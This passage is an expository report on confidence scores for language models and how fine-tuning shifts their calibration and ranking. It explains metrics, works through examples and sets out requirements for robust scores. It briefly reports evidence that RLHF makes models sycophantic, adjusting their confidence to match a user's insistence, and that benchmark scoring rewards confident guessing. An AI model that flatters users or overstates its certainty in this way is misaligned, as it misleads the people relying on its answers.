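# Confidence metrics for language models that stay reliable after fine-tuning: the properties they would need

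## Confidence scores, fine-tuning, and how a score is compared with quality

A confidence score is a number computed from a language model, an input and the model's output, and it should be higher when the output is better. Software uses these scores to decide which answers go straight to the user and which go to a person for checking. An uncertainty score is a confidence score with the sign reversed, and most research on both is called "uncertainty quantification". The measure of output quality depends on the task. It may be an exact match with the reference answer in arithmetic, F1 (a measure of how much the words of two answers overlap) in question answering, or a score such as COMET in translation.

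Most organisations fine-tune a language model before deploying it, training it further on material for their own purpose, and they often keep using the confidence score they had before. This is risky because fine-tuning can change how well a score tracks quality, as *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found for twelve scores.

### Scores from token probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one of them. Write p_t for the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at position t. The probability of a whole output y of L tokens, given the input x, is then the product

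P(y | x) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L

This product already serves as a confidence score, and a respectable one. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, found it difficult to surpass on tasks with short outputs. Its weakness is length. Every further token multiplies the product by a number below one, so a long answer gets a tiny probability however good it is. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms:

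average log probability = (1/L) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_L)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and an average log probability of about −0.34. Exponentiating that average gives 0.71, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this mean as a score between 0 and 1. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that averaging treats long answers as no more uncertain, on the whole, than short ones. When the right answer is typically a name or a date, a long answer may well deserve more doubt.

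Average log probability depends only on the tokens that the model wrote. Average entropy takes in the alternatives as well. If p_t(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v at position t, then

H_t = − Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

average entropy = (1/L) × (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_L)

Suppose the model writes a token to which it gave probability 0.5. The remaining probability may all be on one other token, or it may be spread over fifty tokens at 0.01 each. The log probability of the written token is about −0.69 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.69 with one other token and 2.65 with fifty. High entropy means low confidence, so entropy is an uncertainty score. Both averages take little extra compute because they use only the output already generated for the user, but they require access to the token probabilities.

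### Scores from agreement between samples

Consistency scores measure how far a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. In the simplest version, the score is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, so if seven out of ten are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7. Longer outputs rarely match word for word, so their score combines the similarities between every pair of samples into one number. The randomness can also come from dropout, as in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, which switches off random units inside the network on each run.

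Two sentences can differ in every word order and still mean the same, and a score that compares wording will mistake this for disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to avoid the mistake. They sample a set of answers, sort them into groups with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. For the sorting they use a smaller model that judges whether one text implies another. Two answers share a group only if each implies the other in the context of the question. On 300 pairs labelled by hand this model was right 92.7% of the time for one question-answering dataset and 95.5% for another. The probability p(c | x) of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its group, and

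semantic entropy = − Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Their example is a question about the capital of France. If the answers are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, whether or not answers are grouped by meaning. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the ordinary entropy stays at 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because the two Paris answers now count as one with probability 0.9.

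*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) classifies semantic entropy as a hybrid because it uses token probabilities as well as samples. This report groups it with the consistency scores because its value depends on how much the samples agree in meaning.

Grouping responses by meaning can also make a confident model look uncertain. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a model that is certain of an answer and of many supporting facts, but gives different facts each time it answers. Few of these responses imply one another, so semantic entropy is about as high as if the model were guessing. The paper proposes measuring agreement between responses with the same similarity measure that defines success on the task.

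### Stated confidence and probes

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its own text when asked, as in "I am 80% sure", either along with the answer or in reply to a follow-up question. To compute a related score, P(True), one shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True".

How well this works depends a good deal on the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which instruction-tuned models of three to nine billion parameters, asked for their confidence as a percentage, gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A score that hardly varies cannot separate good answers from bad. Goloburda and colleagues found that, on clear factual questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence ordered answers far better than the stated confidence of two smaller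 open models (0.855 against 0.427 and 0.437, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 a random one).

A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to estimate whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the network computes at every layer as it processes its input. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes with an AUROC (a measure defined below, for which 0.5 is chance) of between 0.6 and 0.8 on items where stated confidence was near chance. So the activations can carry usable information that is missing from the model's stated confidence. However, training a probe requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, and Kuhn and colleagues note that such trained predictors seem unreliable on data unlike their training data.

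### What fine-tuning is

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of target outputs more probable given example inputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward instead of fixed targets. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from these comparisons to assign a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with a high reward more probable. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, such as whether the last number in a solution is right or a program passes its tests.

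Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for any such training. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

### Calibration and ranking ability

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if its values match the frequency of success, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. It has ranking ability if better outputs get higher scores than worse ones, whatever the values are. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help find the wrong answers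 because every answer gets the same score.

Whether a user needs calibration or ranking depends on the decision. Suppose a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a check. Checking then saves money on average whenever the chance of error is above 10%, so the user needs a score of 90% to mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. Now suppose a team has time to review the worst 100 of each day's 1,000 answers. It needs the bad answers to have the lowest scores, but it doesn't matter whether those scores are 0.3 or 0.03. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard ranking as less useful in deployment than calibration, which seems right for a user deciding about a single answer but wrong for the review team.

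Many scores do not have the right form for calibration. An average log probability, for example, is a negative number and cannot be read as "80% right". Vashurin and colleagues observe that such raw scores rank outputs well but can confuse users, and they test several ways of converting them to a scale from 0 to 1. *Confident in a Confidence Score* uses "calibration" differently, to mean what this report calls ranking ability.

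### Four measures

Take N answers, each with a confidence c_i and a label y_i that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups B_1, B_2 and so on by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ_m (size of B_m / N) × | accuracy in B_m − average confidence in B_m |

The ideal calibration error is zero. The result depends on the boundaries between groups, and a confidence score can trivially achieve zero error by assigning every answer the model's overall accuracy.

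The Brier score does without groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and label:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A lower score is again better. The expected score is lowest when the reported confidence is the true probability of being right, so reporting the overall accuracy for every answer no longer gives the best score.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

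AUROC = Pr( score of a right answer > score of a wrong answer )

It requires every answer to be clearly right or wrong. Translations seldom are, so researchers must set a quality threshold above which an output counts as right. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have set this threshold rather arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) avoids the threshold. One discards outputs in order of increasing confidence and records the average quality of those that remain. If the score is any good, this average rises. The area under the resulting curve is then set against two others, from an oracle that discards the truly worst outputs first and from discarding at random:

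PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

A score with a PRR of 1 ranks outputs as well as the oracle, and one with a PRR of 0 does no better than chance. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes scores with a negative PRR as "perverse" because they tend to assign higher confidence to worse outputs.

### A worked example

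Suppose a model gives four answers, with quality 1, 1, 0, 0 and confidence 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except the one with 0.6 and 0.7, so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

For PRR, discard the answers one by one. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, set out the calculation in terms of these retained averages:

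| Answers discarded | Average quality left, discarding by confidence | Average quality left, oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the column | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The middle column dips because the right answer with confidence 0.6 is discarded while the wrong one with confidence 0.7 is kept. Random discarding leaves the average at 0.5 throughout. If we take the mean of each column as its area, PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57.

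ECE needs groups. Let one hold the answers with confidence of at least 0.5, and the other the rest. The upper group has an average confidence of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.67, the lower group 0.2 and 0, and the weighted gap comes to 0.10. (With four groups of equal width it would be 0.15, which shows how much the grouping matters in a small sample.)

Halving every confidence gives 0.45, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.1. All four answers then fall into the lower group, where the average confidence is 0.3 and the accuracy is 0.5.

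| Measure | Original confidences | Halved confidences |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (two groups) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.231 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PRR | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The order of the answers is the same as before, so AUROC and PRR do not change. Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse. If all four answers get a confidence of 0.5, ECE drops to zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 and PRR averages zero when ties are broken at random. The Brier score for these uninformative confidences is 0.25, worse than the original 0.175, because it is sensitive to both calibration and ranking.

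ECE also has versions for graded quality. Wang and Holmes replace the share of correct answers with the quality obtained, and compare this with the quality expected under the model's own probabilities.

Published PRR values need some care because they depend on where the curve stops and how quality is measured. Hardly anyone would discard nearly all of a model's outputs, so researchers often cut the curve short. Goloburda and colleagues stop when 75% of outputs are discarded, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%. In the example above, stopping at 75% leaves PRR at 0.57, but stopping at 50% lowers it to 0.25, even though the answers and scores are the same. PRR also changed with the measure of quality when Kumar and colleagues studied six parsers, which turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning, and tried different ways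 of comparing that graph with the correct one.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A low confidence score can come from an ambiguous question or from a gap in what the model has learned. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the question "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has no single answer until someone names the sport and the competition. A model that has learned the winner of every championship that year may still vary its answers. Its answers may vary just as much on a clear question about an obscure fact it never learned.

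The literature calls uncertainty from the question or the data aleatoric, and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. More training data or a search for the missing fact can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Goloburda and colleagues point out that a user can usually clear up an ambiguous question in a few words, so the common description of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible fits language badly. They also treat clear questions with several right answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert, as a separate case, which the two terms tend to blur.

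One study tested how different sources of uncertainty affect confidence scores, using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another has several, and the third is ambiguous because it omits a detail needed to answer it. All 16 scores, tested on five models, did worse when uncertainty came from something other than the model's lack of knowledge. Output probability had an average PRR of 0.580 on questions with a single answer, 0.417 on those with several right answers, and 0.438 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. Stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 on single-answer questions to 0.262 on those with several right answers.

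When a question has N equally good answers, a sensible model gives each a probability of about 1/N, so one of eight correct answers gets 0.125, which is too low and makes it look like a guess. Checking whether repeated samples agree does not help, because the samples should differ. When a question was ambiguous, the models in this experiment almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one reading and answered it confidently, often the same way each time, so the score was too high. The experiment counted an answer to an ambiguous question as right only if the model asked for clarification. If any sensible reading were accepted, the loss from ambiguity might well be smaller.

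*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a proof that consistency scores are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when the question has no aleatoric uncertainty. The scores could still work without that guarantee, but in the paper's experiments they fell to nearly random on ambiguous questions, which suggests that they often fail.

The cause of uncertainty matters to the user because a missing fact calls for a search or no answer, while an ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question. A single score cannot distinguish the two. *From Answers to Interpretations* therefore estimates ambiguity from the possible readings of the question, before the model answers, because the answers also depend on which facts the model has learned.

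## How fine-tuning changes a score without changing quality

In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, ranking ability fell after supervised fine-tuning in 112 of 216 combinations of score, model and task, and rose in the other 104. Some of these changes are unrelated to output quality. Fine-tuning changes token probabilities, and most confidence scores depend on them, either directly or through the samples a model draws.

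### Sharpening

In supervised fine-tuning, each input comes with one target text, and training lowers the negative log probability of that text. At every position the model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. A training step then pushes the logit of token v in proportion to

(1 if v is the target token, otherwise 0) − p(v)

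A target token that already has probability 0.9 still gets an upward push of 0.1, even though the model would have written it anyway. The push disappears only when the probability reaches 1. Repeated epochs (passes through the same examples) therefore concentrate the model's probability on fewer outputs, which is called sharpening.

More varied data would prevent sharpening. If a question appears many times in the training data, with one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the average loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, as calibration requires. But most fine-tuning sets contain each question once, with one answer, so the loss is lowest when that answer has probability 1. Sharpening is in this sense a kind of overfitting, and we should expect it to get worse with more epochs.

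It is tempting to think that sharpening spoils calibration but leaves ranking alone, since the confidence of every answer goes up. However, some answers go up more than others. Take two questions that a model answers with a single token. On question A the answer has one rival, whose logit is lower by 1. On question B it has six equal rivals, whose logits are lower by 2. Now double all the logits:

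| | Rivals | Original gap in logits | Original confidence | Confidence after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Question B | 6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The model gives the same two answers as before, but it is now more confident in B than in A. The log odds show why. For an answer with n equal rivals and a gap of g, multiplying the logits by k gives

log odds = k × g − log n

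The first term grows with k, while the deduction for the number of rivals stays the same. B has the larger gap, so it overtakes A once k passes log 6, or about 1.8.

Sharpening has ruined a correct ranking if A's answer is right and B's is wrong, and has repaired a bad one if the reverse is true. Its effect on ranking therefore depends on which questions the model gets right. But if calibration was good to begin with, sharpening makes it worse in this example. Suppose the model is right on 73 of every 100 questions like A. Its original confidence of 0.73 was exactly right, but after the doubling, its confidence is too high by 0.15.

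Real fine-tuning does not multiply every logit by the same number, so the example shows only that a reversal is possible. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tracked the average log probability of outputs over ten epochs. From one epoch to the next, this score rose for 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, it rose for 53% of outputs, and in most of those cases (45% of all outputs) F1 did not improve. The score tends to rise for every model and task, as expected from sharpening, but it also falls for many outputs between one epoch and the next.

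The study also examined pairs of outputs in which the better output began an epoch with higher confidence than the worse one and ended it with lower confidence, while remaining the better output. It counted the pairs in which the worse output gained confidence, or the better one lost it, with no change in that output's quality. On question answering, these made up 80–90% of the flipped pairs for BART and 88–98% for Flan-T5, two small older models, but only 1–16% for Llama.

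The highest figure, 99.9% for BART on arithmetic, follows almost from the definition. Arithmetic answers are either right or wrong, so a right answer and a wrong one can keep their quality order only if the first stays right and the second stays wrong. The low figures for Llama are not very reassuring. On question answering, the quality order reversed in about half of Llama's pairs per epoch, compared with 8% for Flan-T5. Few of Llama's outputs kept exactly the same F1, so few could count as unchanged.

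### Closeness to the training data

A model uses the same weights for all its outputs, so training that makes one text more probable also makes similar texts more probable, including wrong answers written in a familiar form.

A company might fine-tune a model on its replies to customers, most of which use the same sentence to state how long a refund takes. When asked about an unusual case, the model might then write this sentence with the wrong number of days. Of the sentence's ten tokens, only the number determines whether the answer is right. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the number a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nine tokens 0.7. Training on the repeated sentence raises those nine to 0.99 but leaves the number at 0.3. The geometric mean of the token probabilities rises from 0.64 to 0.88, although the answer is just as wrong.

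*Confident in a Confidence Score* tested for this effect in BART and Flan-T5. It matched each test item to the most similar training example, using the model's internal representations to measure similarity, and then computed PRR with this similarity in place of quality. A positive value means that average log probability tends to be higher for items close to the training set. The table gives the range of PRR over ten epochs and, in brackets, the number of epochs in which the association was statistically significant.

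| Model | Translation | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.00 to 0.11 (0) | 0.10 to 0.21 (8) | 0.12 to 0.32 (10) |
| Flan-T5 | −0.23 to −0.03 (1) | 0.04 to 0.21 (5) | −0.09 to −0.01 (0) |

The association is small where it exists, and in translation it is absent or reversed. With a consistency score based on dropout, samples also agreed more on items near the training set for Flan-T5 on question answering and BART on arithmetic, so using samples instead of probabilities does not remove the problem.

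I would not put much weight on these numbers as evidence of a cause, and neither should a practitioner choosing a score.

The study does not report the association for the models before fine-tuning, and the values do not rise steadily over the ten epochs. It also does not hold quality constant. A model may answer familiar questions better, which would justify higher confidence on them.

### Loss of variety among samples

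A consistency score treats agreement between samples as a sign that the answer is right. Preference training can increase agreement for another reason. RLHF usually combines its reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various others the remaining 20%. Raters like the style of the wrong answer, so its reward is 0.2 higher than the rest, and β is 0.1. Fine-tuning then multiplies its probability by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling. After rescaling, its probability, and therefore the consistency score, has risen from 0.50 to 0.88, although the most frequent answer is still the same wrong one.

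Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can have this effect even though its reward is accurate. Suppose a model has good reason to give one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it samples them in those proportions, it earns the reward 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it earns the reward 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, which produces a consistency score of 1.0 but an accuracy of 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the related argument that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is the better choice.

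Ranking also gets worse if this goes far enough. When ten samples agree on nearly every question, most right and wrong answers get the same score of 1.0, and AUROC approaches 0.5.

These calculations show what the training rewards, but actual models may stop well short of it. Wang and Holmes inspected the answers of Gemma 2 27B on two question-answering datasets and found that instruction tuning had mostly improved the answers, which varied about as much as before. *Confident in a Confidence Score* also found that supervised fine-tuning produced no clear trend in the agreement between dropout samples. Neither result isolates the effect of preference training, but both are evidence against assuming that a tuned model's samples must have lost their variety.

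### Training on unfamiliar facts

Sometimes the target text contains a fact that the base model never learned. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of that fact, and the model may learn more generally to supply specific details whether or not it knows them. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a respected set of hand-written answers. One answer supports a claim about the movement of brain cells by citing a 2009 paper that is probably too obscure for the model to have learned in pre-training.

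Wu and colleagues tested the effect by removing such material. They split the answers in a fine-tuning set into single claims and used the base model's token probabilities to estimate how uncertain that model was about each claim. They labelled the most uncertain quarter of claims as unfamiliar and had a language model rewrite the answers without them. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B for three epochs on either the original or the reduced answers, and checked the claims that the tuned models made in biographies and in descriptions of little-known subjects.

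Training on the reduced answers instead of the originals raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons, by 1 to 21 percentage points. Llama gained the most. When it was trained on 70% of the main dataset, 49% of its claims in biographies were true with the original answers and 70% with the reduced ones. Adding more of the original answers generally lowered Llama's share of true claims but not Qwen's, perhaps because Qwen is larger and had already learned more of the facts.

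Loss of detail cannot fully explain why models trained on shorter answers make fewer false claims. Llama's answers became less informative in every comparison, but Qwen's often became more informative and were still more truthful. The result also bears on how long one can safely train. Wu and colleagues found harm after three epochs, whereas in earlier work they cite, fine-tuning rarely increased false claims if it stopped before about five.

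The experiment measured whether claims were true but did not test a confidence score, so the link to confidence is an inference. The original training data raised the probability of claims about which the base model was uncertain, and the resulting model made more false claims. If the model also gives those false claims high probability, its score reflects its knowledge less closely than before. Measuring the score separately on true and false claims would show whether this happened.

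### The chat format

Instruction tuning teaches a model to distinguish the user's words from its own. In a 2026 experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it, even though its wording and quality were the same.

A plausible explanation is that the assistant's turns in the training conversations are mostly good answers, so a text's appearance in an assistant turn becomes evidence that it is right. Whatever the cause, the effect of position matters for P(True) and stated confidence, because in both methods the model judges an answer that has to appear somewhere in the conversation. Two teams could use the same model, question and answer and get different scores because they built the prompt differently. A team that moves from a base model to a chat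 model may also change the prompt without realizing that this can change the score.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that RLHF makes models more prone to sycophancy, so that they adjust their confidence to agree with the user's beliefs. A model may therefore give a user's answer less confidence than its own, but more if the user insists on it.

### Instruction tuning, LoRA and RLHF

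In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of training on LLaMA-7B, an open model from that year. They used two sets of instructions and answers, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 hand-written tasks, while OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. They measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in Wikipedia, and the answer to multiple-choice exam questions.

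Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and that further epochs nearly always worsened it more. Accuracy stayed about the same, so this is a fairly direct case of a score changing without a matching change in quality. Tuning on the Alpaca dataset worsened calibration more than tuning on OpenAssistant. They suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are more alike, but admit that this is largely intuition. The two datasets also differ in other ways.

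With LoRA, calibration error often rose by only about 0.001 per epoch, while full fine-tuning made calibration visibly worse. On the exam questions, some tuned models were better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, possibly because they had learned to follow the format. Sharpening would explain much of this pattern, since a small adapter has less capacity to fit each target text and a single epoch gives it less opportunity to do so. It would also explain why longer pre-training improved calibration in the same study, because pre-training data are so large and varied that memorising single targets does little to help a model.

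Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF added no significant calibration error over three epochs, but they started with a model whose calibration instruction tuning on Alpaca had already damaged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the GPT-4 technical report for the seemingly contrary finding that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. That report compared the finished model with the base model. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA, which limits the harm from other training, and took their preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. Their result shows that a light round of RLHF need not make a badly calibrated model worse, but it leaves open whether RLHF would harm a well-calibrated one.

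Both results are now three years old, and developers have published little to update them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Outsiders cannot learn from these reports how much reinforcement learning for reasoning has changed a model's confidence.

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared 15 open base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. On 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, many of the scores they tried were significantly worse calibrated after tuning. The tuned models were not systematically more accurate on multiple choice, so a change in answer quality does not explain the worse calibration.

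Calibration depended heavily on the choice of score. One score rescales the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to 1 and uses the highest. It was well calibrated for most models but very badly for the tuned versions of every Llama 2 and Mistral model in the study. Yet nearly every model, tuned or not, had at least one score with a calibration error of about 0.1 or less. When Moore and colleagues asked the same questions without answer options, some scores became better calibrated after tuning, even though accuracy fell.

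### Calibration by meaning

Tuning can also change how a model words its answers to open questions. Asked for the capital of France, a base model might answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3, and something wrong with 0.2. After instruction tuning teaches it to use full sentences, it might answer "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.8 and something wrong with 0.2. A score based on the most likely wording rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but a score based on meaning stays at 0.8 because the model was already that likely to name Paris.

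Wang and Holmes measured calibration by meaning in Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning. They computed the version of ECE for graded quality from ten sampled answers to each question. GPT-4o mini judged how well the answers agreed with one another and with the reference answer. They used 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

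Fine-tuning worsened calibration much less than earlier results had suggested. A 2023 study of token probabilities found that calibration error rose by 0.1 to 0.2 on three of the same datasets. The increase was far smaller when confidence was measured by meaning, except on TruthfulQA. Rejecting the least certain answers worked about as well after tuning as before, or better, on all the datasets, whereas with token probabilities it had consistently worked worse. Gemma 2 27B often became better calibrated. Some of the difference between the studies may come from the models, since Llama 3.1 did not exist in 2023, but the Paris example shows why a measure based on meaning should be steadier.

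It offers no such protection on multiple choice, where the answer is a single letter. Wording and meaning are then the same, so phrasing cannot explain the harm that Moore and colleagues found. TruthfulQA gives reason for caution on open questions too. Of the three datasets in the comparison with 2023, it was the only one on which tuning significantly improved Llama's answers, and calibration also suffered most there.

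## The properties a robust metric would need

*Confident in a Confidence Score* calls for metrics that are more robust to fine-tuning. We need to define "robust" before we can judge any candidate. Two papers list requirements for related problems. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) lists the conditions under which a model's confidence can be read as a probability. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out how uncertainty should change when a model receives a document along with the question. Neither list deals with fine-tuning. Some of the requirements below come from these papers or from older theorems about classifiers and risk scores, and the others rest on argument alone.

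### A stated range of fine-tunings

None of the usual confidence scores can be robust to every fine-tuning. To see why, take questions with two options, A and B. The model gives A a probability of p and B a probability of 1 − p, and answers with the more probable option. Now suppose that fine-tuning swaps the two probabilities on every question:

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
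| Top probability | max(p, 1 − p) | max(p, 1 − p) |
| Entropy | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | the same |
| Chance that two samples agree | p² + (1 − p)² | the same |
| Accuracy | a | 1 − a |
| AUROC | AUROC | 1 − AUROC |

The model now gives the opposite answer to every question with the same confidence as before, so every answer that was right is now wrong, and vice versa. Wherever a right answer used to have a higher confidence score than a wrong one, the wrong answer now has the higher score. A score that was better than chance before the swap therefore becomes worse than chance after it. For example, a model with an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.75 ends up with 20% and 0.25. PRR changes sign for the same reason.

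An exact swap is artificial, but a company that mixes up two columns in its training spreadsheet could produce something close to one.

The argument applies to any score that depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, regardless of which option gets which share. A score could avoid this problem by including information from another source, such as a second model that answers the question independently, and falling when the two disagree. This helps only to the extent that the outside information about the right answer is correct.

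Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a more general limit for a related problem, in which the classifier stays fixed and the data changes. One can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy from labelled old data and unlabelled new data only if one's assumptions about the change already determine how likely each label is for each new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

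Their example compares two ways data can change. In one, some inputs become more common, but each input keeps the same chance of having each label. In the other, some labels become more common, but each label keeps its typical inputs. Both can produce identical unlabelled data but different error rates for the classifier, so a method that estimates the error rate from that data alone can't be right in both cases.

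Garg and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, but their result extends easily to it for two-option questions, where swapping a model's answers has the same effect on accuracy as swapping the labels. The average of a calibrated confidence score equals the model's accuracy, so a score that stayed calibrated after every fine-tuning would estimate accuracy without labels. No method can do that for every possible change.

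Such a method can still work well for the changes that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. It then estimates accuracy on new examples as the share of them above the same threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Looking for a metric is therefore still worthwhile despite the theorem, but its developers should state the range over which it works.

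A useful range would specify the starting models, the training method, the kind and amount of data, and the number of epochs, all of which can matter. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, varying the number of training examples between 100 and 2,000 significantly changed PRR in 31 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, or in 13 when every run had the same number of training steps. PRR also dropped by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, so success after three epochs is weak evidence that a metric will work after ten. The best score also depended on the epoch. For Qwen 2.5 14B on translation, a score that compares the probabilities of the model's top candidate outputs did well in the early epochs, and one that adds up those probabilities did better later.

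The user should also be able to check that a planned fine-tuning falls within the range. "Ordinary fine-tuning" is too vague. "Up to three epochs of supervised fine-tuning on at most 2,000 examples, with no more than 2% wrong targets" would be specific enough, and it would exclude the mixed-up spreadsheet.

Checking whether the scores are coherent with one another doesn't remove the need to state a range. Matta and colleagues require that a model's confidence in all the possible answers to a question add up to 1, and that a question never get more confidence than an easier one whose answer it includes. The first requirement can be checked without labels, but the swapped model passes it as well as the original does, because p and 1 − p still add up to 1.

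A confidence score can be useful even if it is incoherent. Matta and colleagues gave a Qwen reasoning model two-step questions, then gave it only the second step of each, with the answer to the first supplied. A consistency score based on 16 samples was higher for the full question 31% of the time, although the full question can only be harder. Yet the same score had an AUROC of 0.825 on factual questions. Incoherence is worth reporting, but measuring it is a poor substitute for testing whether the score tracks quality.

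### Response to real change

A robust confidence metric has to change when fine-tuning changes which questions the model answers well. Scores computed from the base model and reused after fine-tuning would be stable, but they couldn't reflect those changes. Suppose the base model is good at general questions and bad at questions about a company's products. If fine-tuning reverses this, the old scores will still be higher for the general questions, even though the model is now more accurate on the product questions.

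A score can be nearly constant without anyone having intended it, so a small change is evidence of reliability only if the score could have changed more. Matta and colleagues measured how much three scores changed when they rephrased a question without changing its meaning. Stated confidence and P(True) changed by about 0.025 on average, while the consistency score changed by 0.163. The first two were stable because they were stuck near their extreme values, and their AUROC on factual questions was below 0.6.

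How should it change? The closest published answer comes from Soudani and colleagues. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. They compare the answer a model gives by itself with the answer it gives after seeing a trustworthy document, and propose five rules:

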